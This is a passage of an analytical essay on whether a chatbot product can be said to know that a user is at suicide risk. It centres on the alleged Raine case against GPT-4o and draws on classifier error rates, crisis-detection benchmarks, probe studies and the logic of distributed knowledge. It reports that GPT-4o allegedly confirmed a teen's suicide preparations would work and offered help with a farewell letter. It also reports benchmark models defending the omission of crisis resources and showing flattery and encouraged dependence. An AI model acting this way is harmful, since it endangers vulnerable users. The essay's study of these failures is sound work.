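Flags on the same user are rarely independent. A novelist writing about a suicidal character will trigger the classifier in chapter one and again in chapter two for the same reason. Suppose 90 of the 100 wrongly flagged users were flagged by accident, perhaps because of an odd turn of phrase, and the other 10 are novelists, researchers or worried friends whose subject triggers a flag every time. Further flags will gradually separate the accidental cases from the rest, but they will never separate the 14 people at risk from those 10, so the probability that a repeatedly flagged user is at risk levels off at just under 60%.

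A language model can repeat the same error when it is run several times on the same session, as happened with data from the mental-health chatbot Ash. Stamatis and colleagues ran a model four times over each of 10,000 real sessions from September 2025, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. At least one run flagged 576 of the sessions. If the runs had been independent and together flagged that many sessions, fewer than one session in the 10,000 would be expected to get three flags. In a second batch from December, clinicians reviewed 68 sessions that had at least three flags but that Ash's own classifier had not detected. They found no suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 33.

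A classifier can also miss the same kind of message repeatedly. One Ash user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, but the classifier did not respond when the user later wrote only in the code. Many unflagged messages from this person would therefore be little more reassuring than one.

The 377 flags that the Raines allege are therefore not equivalent to 377 separate tests of whether Adam was at risk. The count also depends on how many messages he sent. At the illustrative error rate of 1%, someone who sends 300 harmless messages a day would collect 21 false flags a week. Still, it would be unreasonable to dismiss 377 flags. They might come from heavy use, a persistent but harmless subject, or a person in danger, and reading a few of the messages would often show which. According to the complaint, Adam wrote about his own suicide attempts,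 which is much stronger evidence of risk than the number of flags.

### Single messages and whole conversations

Some newer detectors read several messages together. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested one built by their company, Sword Health. A small classifier reads each message along with everything before it, and a reasoning model checks whatever the classifier flags. The team generated conversations between chatbots and simulated patients based on real accounts of mental-health problems. Five psychologists then marked where a risk of harm to self or others appeared. The team also ran the detector on single human-written messages from two public datasets.

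| Test | What the software judged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public classifier, in Nelson and colleagues | Single simulated messages | 0.42 | 0.999 |
| The same classifier | Single human-written messages | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Sword Health's detector, in Areias and colleagues | Single human-written prompts | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| The same detector | Single Reddit posts | 0.88 | 0.94 |
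| The same detector | Each turn of a simulated conversation | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| The same detector | Whole simulated conversations | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The tests used different material, so small differences between rows mean little. The last two rows, however, come from the same conversations. The detector caught 92% of the risky conversations but only 57% of the individual turns that the psychologists had marked. Timing explains part of this gap. In about 35% of the risky conversations, the detector raised its first flag at least one turn later than the psychologists did. The psychologists themselves chose the same turn in only 61% of the risky conversations that more than one of them had identified. A whole conversation also gives a detector more chances to catch the risk and to raise a false alarm, which fits the lower specificity.

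The signs may also come late in a conversation. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested models on Chinese group chats, revealing only part of each conversation at first. With 30% visible, the models easily recognized chats unrelated to suicide risk, but they were poor at recognizing suicide attempts until they had most of the conversation. A detector that stops early could therefore miss some of the most urgent cases.

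Real conversations are a harder test than simulated ones. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations without telling them the software's ratings. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. The language model that judged the sessions had flagged all six, along with five others. Its specificity was therefore 99.2%, but nearly half of its flags were wrong. Six cases are too few to establish its sensitivity, which could be as low as 54%. Across all 20,000 sessions in the audit, clinicians confirmed 80 cases that Ash's own classifier had missed, though the conversational model had offered crisis resources in 77 of them.

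A detector can assess only what a person chose to write, even when it processes all of it. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) notes that most methods work on explicit statements but fail on indirect ones. It also cites a clinical study in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations.

To detect that a person is at risk, a product would have to connect their separate conversations over weeks or months. OpenAI's safety summaries are a step in that direction. OpenAI reports that, in tests spanning several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. This figure measures the generator's replies, not the share of people at risk whom the product identifies.

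### What a flag can support

A flag is reasonable evidence that the message contains self-harm content, provided one knows the category, the threshold and roughly how often the classifier errs on similar texts.

A single flag is a reason to look further into whether a person is at risk, but it is seldom enough to justify believing that they are. Predicting what will happen to the person is harder still. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes an earlier survey of 17 machine-learning models for predicting suicide. Most of the models separated higher-risk from lower-risk people well, but for most of them, no more than 1% of the people they singled out later died by suicide.

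A flag cannot establish that this person needs intervention now, because that also depends on timing and on what help is already available. On the illustrative figures, an employee who saw one flag and concluded that the user was in danger would be wrong about seven times in eight, and right only by luck the rest of the time.

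## What the language model can be said to know about a user

A flag classifies a message, but GPT-4o allegedly also answered a question about Adam Raine himself when it told him in March that what he described "sounds like active suicidal ideation". If a school counsellor had written that to him, most people would say she knew he was at risk.

The claim was true, and Adam's own account of his thoughts and preparations supported it well, so two of the conditions on knowledge raise little difficulty. It is harder to say whether GPT-4o believed the claim. A counsellor who writes such a sentence believes it, and will still believe it the next morning when she decides whom to call. Whether GPT-4o was in any comparable state depends on what "GPT-4o" refers to and on what it would take for a language model to believe something.

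### Four candidates for the knower

The trained weights are the easiest candidate to rule out. They do not change while a user chats, so they held nothing about Adam from his conversations. They may encode the general fact that people who have prepared for a suicide attempt are in danger, but a textbook on suicide prevention also contains that fact without containing anything about its individual readers. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued that a bare model that supplies "Burundi" when someone asks which country lies south of Rwanda has found a likely next word, which is different from knowing where Burundi is. He was more open to talk of belief when the model is part of a larger system, particularly one that can check its statements against the world.

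The running model is the weights as used to process one conversation. Researchers call the numbers it computes from the text in its context *activations*. If GPT-4o was ever in a state that was about Adam, that state was in these activations. The next chat begins without any of it unless other software copies something over.

People may also mean the character, the "I" who wrote that it would not look away. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* describes training as pushing models to "act like a character with human-like characteristics". *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, recommends describing chatbots this way. In one of its examples, a chatbot playing twenty questions claims to have an object in mind. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also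 fits the earlier replies, so it had never settled on one. Similarly, the chatbot could have written "I know what you're asking" because the line suits a devoted confidant. However, a model can play a confidant convincingly only if it keeps track of what the other person has said. The role-play account is therefore a reason to distrust the word "I", but it does not settle what the running model represented about Adam.

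The model together with stored memory is the only candidate that could have lasted from March to April. But the Raines mention only two memory entries, Adam's age and his "primary lifeline" remark, and neither records the conclusion that he was suicidal. Stored notes also affect a reply only when they are in the model's context, so this candidate can do nothing without the running model.

### Whether a language model can believe anything

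In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world according to each of the main philosophical theories of representation. A mind also needs stable dispositions to act on what it represents, and they found the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have these.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, and reason that whoever answers a question knows something and whoever knows something believes it. On this view, since GPT-4o answered Adam's question correctly, it knew the answer. Cappelen and Dever reject the objection that it was "just" predicting words, because a low-level description of a process does not rule out a higher-level description. They also argue that the impression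 of talking to an agent quickly wears off with the 1960s chatbot ELIZA but survives long exchanges with current models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues reply in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that a more consistent performance might only strengthen the same illusion.

An argument based on behaviour must include all of it. If a correct answer in March is evidence that GPT-4o believed Adam was suicidal, its alleged offer to help with a farewell letter is also relevant evidence.

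Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson argue in *LLMs Don't Know Anything* (2024) that it is a mistake to treat a language model as an agent, because it is only a model, and that predicting does not amount to understanding causes. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, calls such systems "formal language models, not knowledge models". He argues that the meaning of words cannot matter to these systems and that their purposes come from the organizations that deploy them. Those organizations do have interests and may have knowledge, so people should direct their claims at the organizations. A court could accept this last point whatever it thought about the model.

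Rehak also denies that these systems have any internal representation of their situation, a claim that experiments can test. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied how a small model, Pythia-1B, distinguishes a fact from someone else's belief about it. They switched off a single attention head, one of the units that move information between words. The model's accuracy at reporting another person's belief fell from 86% to 34%, but it still answered 71% of questions about the fact itself. Switching off three other heads cut its accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and left its reports of other people's beliefs intact. Wang and colleagues use "belief" in an operational sense and claim nothing about consciousness, but their result is hard to explain if the model has no internal record of who thinks what.

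### Four tests for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) say they think Shanahan too quickly infers how a system works from what it is trained to do. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth because doing so helped them reproduce. A model trained to predict text might likewise track the truth because it helps with prediction. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether it does, and propose four criteria for answering the question.

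The criteria apply to a pattern of activations that marks a claim as true or false, and each can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Researchers look for such patterns with a *probe*, a small separate program that learns to detect a property from the activations alone, without seeing the text. Nobody has published the activations from Adam's chats, so the replies are only indirect evidence of what a probe might have found.

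*Accuracy* requires the pattern to be right in most cases where the model ought to have a true belief. One correct reply cannot establish this, especially as Adam had supplied the word "suicidal". In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) ran a larger test on four small open models. They took 400 posts from one collection and 600 from another, half of them about self-harm, and trained probes on the activations at every layer. Given one post of each kind, the best probe for each model ranked the self-harm post higher 70 to 82% of the time in the first collection and 92 to 97% in the second. In the first, the probes tended to miss figurative posts and to wrongly flag mental-health advocacy and descriptions of someone else's crisis. The pattern they found therefore seems closer to "this text is about self-harm" than to "this writer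 is at risk", a limitation shared by the moderation classifiers.

Larger models may represent more. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model would probably need something like a concept of despair to estimate how much danger a particular user is in, though having the concept does not mean it has made that estimate.

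*Coherence* requires the pattern to be logically consistent and to hold when sentences are reworded. If a model represents "Adam is in danger" as true, it should represent "Adam is safe" as false. Some earlier probes for truth failed this test badly. The accuracy of one set fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60% when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". GPT-4o's replies in March did better, since it changed "suicidal ideation" to "active suicidal ideation" in a sensible response to worse news.

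*Uniformity* requires the same pattern to work across different subjects. A belief that Adam was in danger should be present whether he describes his feelings, sends a photograph or asks for help with homework. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity in current models, because the pattern for truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros trained a separate probe for each of their two collections of posts, so their results do not show whether one pattern works for both. GPT-4o allegedly treated Adam's last photograph as a practical matter at first, so whatever it had represented when he talked about his feelings apparently did not carry over fully to a discussion of an object.

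*Use* is the hardest criterion to apply. The model must draw on the pattern to determine what it writes, as one draws on a belief. On the last night, after naming the danger, GPT-4o allegedly confirmed that Adam's preparations could work. In the same reply, GPT-4o also wrote that it would not look away, and it mentioned his date. His intention therefore influenced the tone and subject of the reply, but it did not stop the generator from giving the technical confirmation.

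Herrmann and Levinstein point out that behaviour depends on aims as well as beliefs. True beliefs are as useful to a system that aims to deceive as to one that aims to tell the truth. A model trained largely to please people could use an accurate representation of Adam's state to sound understanding. The harmful part of the reply is therefore compatible with the model believing that he was in danger, though without the concern that a person with that belief would normally have.

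Researchers can test whether a model uses a pattern by altering it and observing the output, as Wang and colleagues did with their attention heads. Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) made the closest attempt in mental health, in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*. They wrote 653 ambiguous requests for support, reworded each in five ways, for instance as formal documentation or as an institutional matter, and gave them to seven small models. A probe of the models' activations distinguished replies that stayed close to what the user said from replies that added interpretation. Its accuracy was 72 to 83% on wordings it had not trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. Pushing the activations in one direction partly changed how several of the models replied.

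This shows that an internal pattern can affect how far a model reads into a user's words, but not that the pattern represents the user's risk. Bedoui and colleagues left out explicit crisis language and took the activations at the end of each reply, so their probe may partly have detected what the model had just written. For the Raine case, the informative experiment would be to replay the chats through GPT-4o, remove whatever pattern separates users at risk from others, and check whether the referrals to crisis lines disappear along with the sympathetic words.

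### Knowledge without action

One reading of the last exchange is that GPT-4o knew and failed to act. Recent tests show a milder gap between recognizing a crisis and acting on it in many models. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) ran 25 models three times each through 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side, and each conversation had a checklist for a good reply. In 36,337 of the resulting conversations, the model's reply met every checklist item for recognizing the crisis. In 35.3% of those, it missed at least one specified action, such as naming the right crisis service. The lowest rate for any model was 15.9%.

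Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these replies and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help at some point in the conversation. The usual failure was incomplete advice, which is very different from what the Raines allege. The test also measures recognition by what the reply contains, so it cannot show that the reply came from a belief.

A follow-up experiment gives more direct evidence on whether the models knew better. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models one of their own failed replies next to a reply that did what the clinicians wanted, and asked which was the better message to send. They then asked which reply satisfied the item that the failed reply had missed. About 85% of the lost marks were for items where the model had not preferred the reply that satisfied the item, but correctly identified it when told about the item. In 39% of such cases involving crisis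 resources, the model argued that leaving them out had been right.

Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgment *akrasia*, or weakness of will. A smoker who lights a cigarette while thinking she shouldn't is akratic. The models in this experiment mostly were not, because they rated their own replies as better. They were more like a clinician who follows a different standard of care than one who knows what to do and doesn't do it.

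*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) examines a related conflict, in which an agent believes something while also believing that its evidence does not justify the belief. Such an agent is *epistemically akratic*. In Agolli's example, an AI agent correctly concludes that a piece of software has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator then warns, wrongly in this instance, that investigations of this kind are usually defective. The agent accepts the warning but keeps its conclusion.

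GPT-4o's alleged conduct does not fit this definition, since nothing in the complaint suggests that it judged its own conclusion about Adam to be unjustified. But Agolli also distinguishes between the information a system contains, the information that shapes which conclusions it keeps, and the information available when it assesses those conclusions. These are usually the same in a person, but they can differ in a language model. For example, a probe might find information about a user's risk that has no influence on the model's advice. A model might also answer correctly when a user asks whether he seems suicidal, but not use that answer when he asks about something practical.

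Agolli's main argument also suggests how a generator should handle doubt. Suppose it has concluded that a user is suicidal, and he then says he was only describing a character in a story. This gives the generator a reason to question its conclusion, but Agolli argues that such a reason can justify checking further or delaying action without requiring the agent to give up the belief. A generator that followed this advice would ask about the story before answering a dangerous question.

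### Knowledge that does not carry across turns

GPT-4o may have represented the danger when Adam described it and later lost that representation. A loss between chats is easy to explain, because the March conversation may not have been in the context in April. Within a chat, earlier messages remain in the context until it fills up, but the model may give them little weight. The primer *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have described difficulties in keeping a model's behaviour safe over a long conversation.

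Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested part of this with mental health support workers in London. They scripted 21 user messages about everyday matters such as cooking and answering a friend. The user also gives five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as sleeping badly. There were two versions, one with all five hints in the last message and one with the hints spread through the conversation. Two of the support workers decided how strong the final reply should be, from gently suggesting help to putting the user's safety before the task. Their expectations were almost the same for both versions.

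| Model | Met the standard, hints together | Met the standard, hints spread out | At least suggested support, hints spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

Every model had received all five hints by the last message in both versions, but four of the six hardly ever gave a strong enough reply when the hints were spread out. Peart and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which three assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when a single prompt combined the user's statements and in 50% when the same statements came over five turns. The combined prompt told the assistants to consider everything the user had said, so they may have been able to connect the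 statements but seldom did so without that instruction.

These results do not prove that the models failed to notice the hints. Peart and colleagues suggest that the difference may come partly from the developers' rules. In its specification, OpenAI tells its models not to override what the user has asked for, while Anthropic, in its guidelines, asks Claude to protect the user's interests and offer information he has not requested. A model could register five signs of distress and still answer the question about dinner because of how its developer trained it. The scoring also covered only the last reply, so a model that had suggested seeing a doctor earlier in the conversation received no credit. None of the hints was an explicit statement of suicidal intent, and the test ran without the classifiers and memory of a finished product.

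The evidence is less clear on whether safe behaviour weakens as explicit talk of suicide continues. Rein and colleagues found lower scores in conversations of several turns (68.5%) than in single exchanges (74.2%), but the longer conversations may have been harder. They gave up trying to measure decline turn by turn because the clinicians' ratings of individual turns hardly agreed. They also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, and 18 contained a serious failure, most often flattery or encouragement of dependence. The testers were trying to provoke failures from a single model, so this shows that long conversations can go wrong but not how often.

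Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs must be over time, though they think it may be reasonable to require some stability within a conversation. A state that disappears whenever the subject changes would be a poor basis for saying that GPT-4o knew about Adam "for months". But forgetting cannot explain the last exchange, because the acknowledgement and the harmful confirmation are in the same reply.

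### Words without belief

On the most sceptical reading, "active suicidal ideation" was just the kind of phrase that follows messages like Adam's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. An observer can test this by varying the circumstances, for instance by checking whether the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical. Smith and colleagues note that trained refusals in language models raise the same problem, because some models seem to reason about a request while others react to its surface features.

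The equivalent test for suicide risk is whether a model still recognizes the danger when the user doesn't express it in the usual words. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but to only 51.9% of implicit ones. They also cite a study by Wei and colleagues in which simulated users revealed their intentions only through references that someone familiar with their culture would recognize. GPT-4o mentioned the suicide risk in 8.3% of its responses, and the later GPT-5 did so in 41.7%. GPT-4o's recognition of danger therefore seems to have depended heavily on explicit language, though some of these failures may reflect missing cultural knowledge.

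The conversation on the last night partly fits this pattern, since GPT-4o acknowledged Adam's purpose only after he stated it. But it had earlier offered to talk if he had another reason for asking, which suggests that it had already registered a second possible meaning and was not reacting to explicit words alone.

It is therefore reasonable to say that GPT-4o, with that conversation in its context, recognized that Adam was describing an intention to kill himself. This is knowledge in the modest, functional sense that Lin allows, because GPT-4o used the information to describe his state and choose its tone. The complaint gives much less reason to attribute the counsellor's kind of knowledge to GPT-4o, because the same information did not reliably affect what it helped him do.

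## Distributed knowledge that no single component has

Adam Raine allegedly told GPT-4o his intention directly, so a single component received it. In other cases, the important facts may be spread across the product. Stored memory may contain a user's age while a classifier has just flagged his message for suicidal intent. No component then has the combined fact that a child has written about ending his life, though one might say that the product as a whole knows it. Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that studies knowledge, has a precise concept for such cases, *distributed knowledge*, which computer scientists use to reason about networks of machines.

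According to *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know that fact. Suppose one employee knows that a user lives in Ohio, and another knows that the Ohio crisis line is closed tonight. Neither knows that the user's local crisis line is closed tonight, but the pair has distributed knowledge of it.

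Logicians make this precise by listing possibilities, the different ways things might be. Each member can use its information to rule some of them out. A member knows *p* if *p* is true in every possibility it can't rule out. A group has distributed knowledge of *p* if *p* is true in every possibility that no member can rule out.

"Know" is a technical word here. Halpern and Moses require only that what a member knows is true and depends on the member's history, meaning what it started with and has received since. A processor can meet both conditions without believing anything. In this logic, a component knows something if its state settles a question correctly. This is much closer to detection than to a human reviewer's knowledge that a user is in danger.

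### Four possibilities and two components

A user may or may not be a minor, and his latest message may or may not express suicidal intent, which gives four possible combinations. Suppose he is a minor and the message does express intent. Memory contains his correct age but nothing about the message, and the classifier has correctly assessed the message but received no information about his age.

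| Possibility | Open given memory | Open given the classifier | Open given both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor, intent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Minor, no intent | Yes | No | No |
| 3. Adult, intent | No | Yes | No |
| 4. Adult, no intent | No | No | No |

Memory leaves open possibilities {1, 2}, and the classifier leaves open possibilities {1, 3}. Only possibility 1 is in both sets, so the pair has distributed knowledge that a minor has expressed suicidal intent, although neither component knows it.

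Halpern and Moses rank distributed knowledge as the weakest of several kinds of group knowledge. In the next, *someone* in the group knows the fact, as when the memory component stores the user's age. Above that, *everyone* knows it. The strongest is *common knowledge*, in which everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Halpern and Moses illustrate the difference between the last two with a puzzle about muddy children. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both know that at least one child is muddy. But Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she does not know that Bob knows. Their father then announces that at least one of them is muddy. Both already knew this, but the announcement makes it common knowledge. When he asks whether they can prove that they are muddy, both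 say no. Alice then reasons that Bob would have said yes if she were clean, so she must be muddy too, and Bob reasons in the same way.

How much these states differ depends on the system's design. Halpern and Moses point out that if several processors share one memory and their knowledge consists of its contents, all the states coincide. If the processors have separate memories and communicate over a network, the states differ, and each makes some task possible that the one below it does not. A chatbot product with separate classifiers, profiles and logs is more like the second arrangement. A program that must treat minors differently in a crisis needs to have both facts itself, that the user is a minor and that the user is in crisis, because it can't act on facts that are only distributed among other components.

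Even perfect pooling would give the product only evidence that the user is in danger. Memory and the classifier together cover the user's age and the message, but not whether the user is at risk. Adding that as a third question makes eight possibilities, and the two components together leave two of them open. In one, the minor who wrote the message is in danger, and in the other, the minor is safe.

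### When a component is wrong

Suppose the classifier misreads the message and reports no intent. It leaves open {2, 4}, and memory still leaves open {1, 2}. The only possibility in both sets is number 2, a minor whose message expresses no intent, so pooling the results leads to a false conclusion. The error can't be detected from the combined information, because the two results are compatible.

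A different problem arises when components disagree. Suppose a text classifier reports intent, leaving {1, 3}, and an image classifier reports none, leaving {2, 4}. No possibility is in both sets. A statement counts as distributed knowledge if it is true in every remaining possibility, so when none remain, every statement counts, including both that the user is a minor and that he is an adult.

Strictly speaking, neither case involves distributed knowledge, because the formal notion assumes members whose information is never wrong, and moderation classifiers are often wrong. Only truths can be known, so members who have only knowledge never rule out the actual situation, and pooling their knowledge doesn't rule it out either. As Lindqvist, Velázquez-Quesada and Ågotnes (2024) explain in *Variations on distributed belief*, beliefs can rule it out. A group's combined beliefs may therefore be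 contradictory even when each member's beliefs are consistent.

Some apparent conflicts disappear once somebody specifies what each result is about. The Raines allege that a photograph of an object scored 0% for self-harm on the night Adam told the chatbot what he intended. "This picture shows no self-harm" and "this text expresses intent" can both be true. They conflict only if a program or a reader takes both as answers to whether the user expressed intent. An operator can also treat the absence of a flag as no information, not as a finding of no intent. The mistaken classifier in the first case would then leave all four possibilities open, and pooling would yield only that the user is a minor, which is true but isn't a warning.

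Combining information that cannot all be correct requires a rule. Lindqvist and colleagues propose two, both of which use the largest subgroups whose members can pool their beliefs without contradiction. Suppose memory records that the user is a minor, a text classifier reports suicidal intent, and an image classifier reports none. Memory then forms one such subgroup with the text classifier and another with the image classifier. A *cautious* group believes only what every subgroup supports, so it believes only that the user is a minor. A *bold* group believes whatever at least one subgroup supports, so it believes that a minor has expressed suicidal intent and, separately, that he has not. A bold rule might suit an operator who wants to offer a helpline number on slight evidence, but its results would not count as knowledge.

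Neither rule accounts for how strong each report is. *Graded Distributed Belief* (Lorini and Rozplokhas, 2025) gives every piece of information a whole-number weight and adds up the weights across the group. Suppose the text classifier's report of intent has weight 3 and the image classifier's contrary report has weight 1. The *disagreement* in the pair is the smallest weight that must be removed to make the rest consistent, which is 1. The pair's belief in intent has strength 2, because the conclusion survives the removal of any information with a total weight of 2 or less, but not the removal of the text report.

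This handles a weak objection sensibly, but adding the weights assumes that the members are independent and deserve equal trust. If two classifiers make the same mistake for the same reason, the mistake counts twice. Someone would also have to choose how to convert a classifier's score into a weight, and a bad choice could let a wrong answer given with high confidence outweigh a correct one given with low confidence.

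### Pooling evidence

Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes (2025), in *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)*, start from the problem that people who can be wrong cannot tell which of their beliefs are knowledge and which only seem to be, so they cannot share only what they know. The best such people can do is share all their evidence and work out what it supports.

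In their model, an agent knows something if she has true evidence for it that is compatible with all her other evidence. Two people can therefore each know a fact separately and lose that knowledge when they talk. Their example is the trial of Charles for the murder of his wife, Daisy, in which either the killing or the intent to kill would make him guilty. Alice, who leads the jury, has true testimony that he was asking about a life insurance payout days before Daisy died. She also has a false alibi from his friend. Bob, the detective, has a drunk witness who correctly identified Charles as the killer, and love letters that Charles forged to suggest he meant no harm.

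Alice knows that Charles is guilty, because the alibi she knows about does not contradict her evidence of intent, which is the insurance testimony. Bob knows it too, because his letters do not contradict his witness. If they shared all their evidence, the alibi would cast doubt on the witness and the letters would cast doubt on the insurance testimony. They would then have reasonable doubt about Charles's guilt, even though each had known of it before sharing.

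The same could happen to two people reviewing a chat. One has read tonight's messages and knows that the user is serious. The other has an old profile note that wrongly describes the user as a crime novelist. After they share this information, neither may be justified in believing that the user is in danger, even though he is. Under the standard definition, adding a member to a group can never reduce its distributed knowledge. Baltag and colleagues argue that a realistic notion of group knowledge has to allow this kind of loss once members can be wrong. More connections between a product's components would therefore give it more evidence, but could also let a misleading note cancel an accurate warning.

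### Knowledge that may be available to nobody

The definition doesn't require the members to exchange anything. Memory and the classifier could run on servers with no connection between them, and the pair would still have distributed knowledge that a minor had expressed suicidal intent. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) calls distributed knowledge a kind of hypothetical knowledge. The members could learn the fact by combining what they know, but the group has distributed knowledge of it even if they never do.

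*Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (Ågotnes and Wáng, 2016) suggests that distributed knowledge could be the knowledge of a third party outside the group who has access to what every member knows. This person need not exist. A lawyer who obtained both the memory entries and the flags through discovery after a user's death would come close to filling the role. She would know that a minor had written about suicide, but she would have learned it long afterwards, and her knowing it is no evidence that anybody did at the time.

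The components must also have had the information at the relevant time, so flags computed only after the user's death do not count.

A fact can go unnoticed even when one component has all the information needed to infer it. If a log stored every flag with its date, the increase in weekly flags would follow from that log alone. Standard epistemic logic treats an agent as knowing everything that follows from what it knows, so the log would "know" the trend even if no program had counted the flags. Burrieza and Fernández-Fernández redefine distributed knowledge for agents with limited resources in *Distributed explicit knowledge and collective awareness*, separating what is implicit in the agents' information from what they know explicitly. The pattern that Adam's parents say an analysis of his chats "would have revealed" was at most implicit in this sense, and moving the records to a single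 database would not have made it explicit.

### When communication can make it a member's knowledge

Van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer (1995), in *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed (Neither Is It Always Implicit)*, describe three computer scientists working on a famous theorem. Two have each proved a lemma, and the third has proved that the theorem follows from the two lemmas. If they met at a conference, they could complete the proof. Van der Hoek and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to call the proof distributed over the group if the scientists have no way of combining their parts. They therefore propose a *principle of full communication*, under which whatever a group knows in this sense should follow from statements that its individual members know and could pass on.

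The standard definition does not satisfy this principle. *Exploring Logical Perspectives on Distributed Information and its Dynamics* (Roelofsen, 2005) gives a small counterexample. Suppose *p* could be false in only two ways. One member has ruled out the first and the other has ruled out the second, so *p* is distributed knowledge. But no sentence in the members' language is true of one way and false of the other, so neither member can tell the other which one to exclude, and neither can learn *p* however long they talk.

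A product may contain a similar gap, because a classifier that outputs only categories and scores between 0 and 1 cannot pass on anything else it represents, such as who is speaking.

Roelofsen also showed that the principle holds exactly when every statement compatible with everything the members know and could express is true in at least one possibility that all the members leave open. This is the case whenever there are finitely many possibilities and each has a description that fits it alone. The four possibilities about the user meet that requirement. For example, "minor, intent" describes only the first. The obstacle in that example is therefore purely practical. The sentence "the user is a minor" would be enough if it reached a component that already had the classifier's result and could combine the two.

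Galimullin and Kuijer compare twelve definitions of distributed knowledge, which differ in how the members share information, how much they share, whether they take turns, and whether one member or all of them must learn the fact. Several are equivalent. If each member shares a single statement, it makes no difference whether they do so in turn or all at once. The standard definition is the most permissive about the means of sharing, and would even let the members merge their databases or neural networks without putting anything into words. A lawyer who relies on that definition therefore assumes a kind of integration that engineers might not have been able to build.

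Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi's textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge* (1995) describes distributed knowledge as what members could deduce by pooling what they know. Ågotnes and Wáng think such descriptions can mislead, because some statements that are distributed knowledge become false once members pool what they know. For example, a product's memory and classifier might have distributed knowledge that "the user is a minor and the classifier has no information about his age." Memory supplies the first half and the classifier's own state supplies the second. If memory passes on the age, the second half becomes false, and the pair can learn only that the statement *was* true before they communicated.

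Ågotnes and Wáng therefore add a separate operator for what is true after a group has shared everything, and use it to prove that sharing can turn a fact into common knowledge if and only if the group had distributed knowledge beforehand that the fact would be true afterwards. This condition is easy to meet for facts that do not change when two programs exchange data, such as a user's age or the meaning of a message he has already sent, but not for facts about which component lacked which information.

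These results assume that every member of the group takes part in the exchange. In Roelofsen's later chapters, a message can travel only where a channel runs from sender to receiver. He calls a fact *potential knowledge* if the group can make it common knowledge through a finite series of messages over its channels. Some groups can't do this even when every message arrives. In his example, one of three generals has a piece of news, and the generals can send one another only private messages. Two messages are enough to inform everyone, but no number of messages will produce common knowledge, because each one leaves a general unaware that it was sent.

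A chatbot product rarely needs common knowledge. Giving the generator both facts may be enough for a safer reply, and that could require only one link. Whether a product has that link depends on how it is built.

Some members of a group may share knowledge without the others noticing. In *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois, 2026), Anne and Bill secretly share what they know, and a third person, Cath, still considers it possible that Anne is ignorant. An investigator reading a product's records can miss an exchange in the same way. If she finds no trace of a user's age in the generator's context, she can conclude that the generator did not have it there, but another program may still have combined the age with a flag.

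### What an integrated product could have worked out

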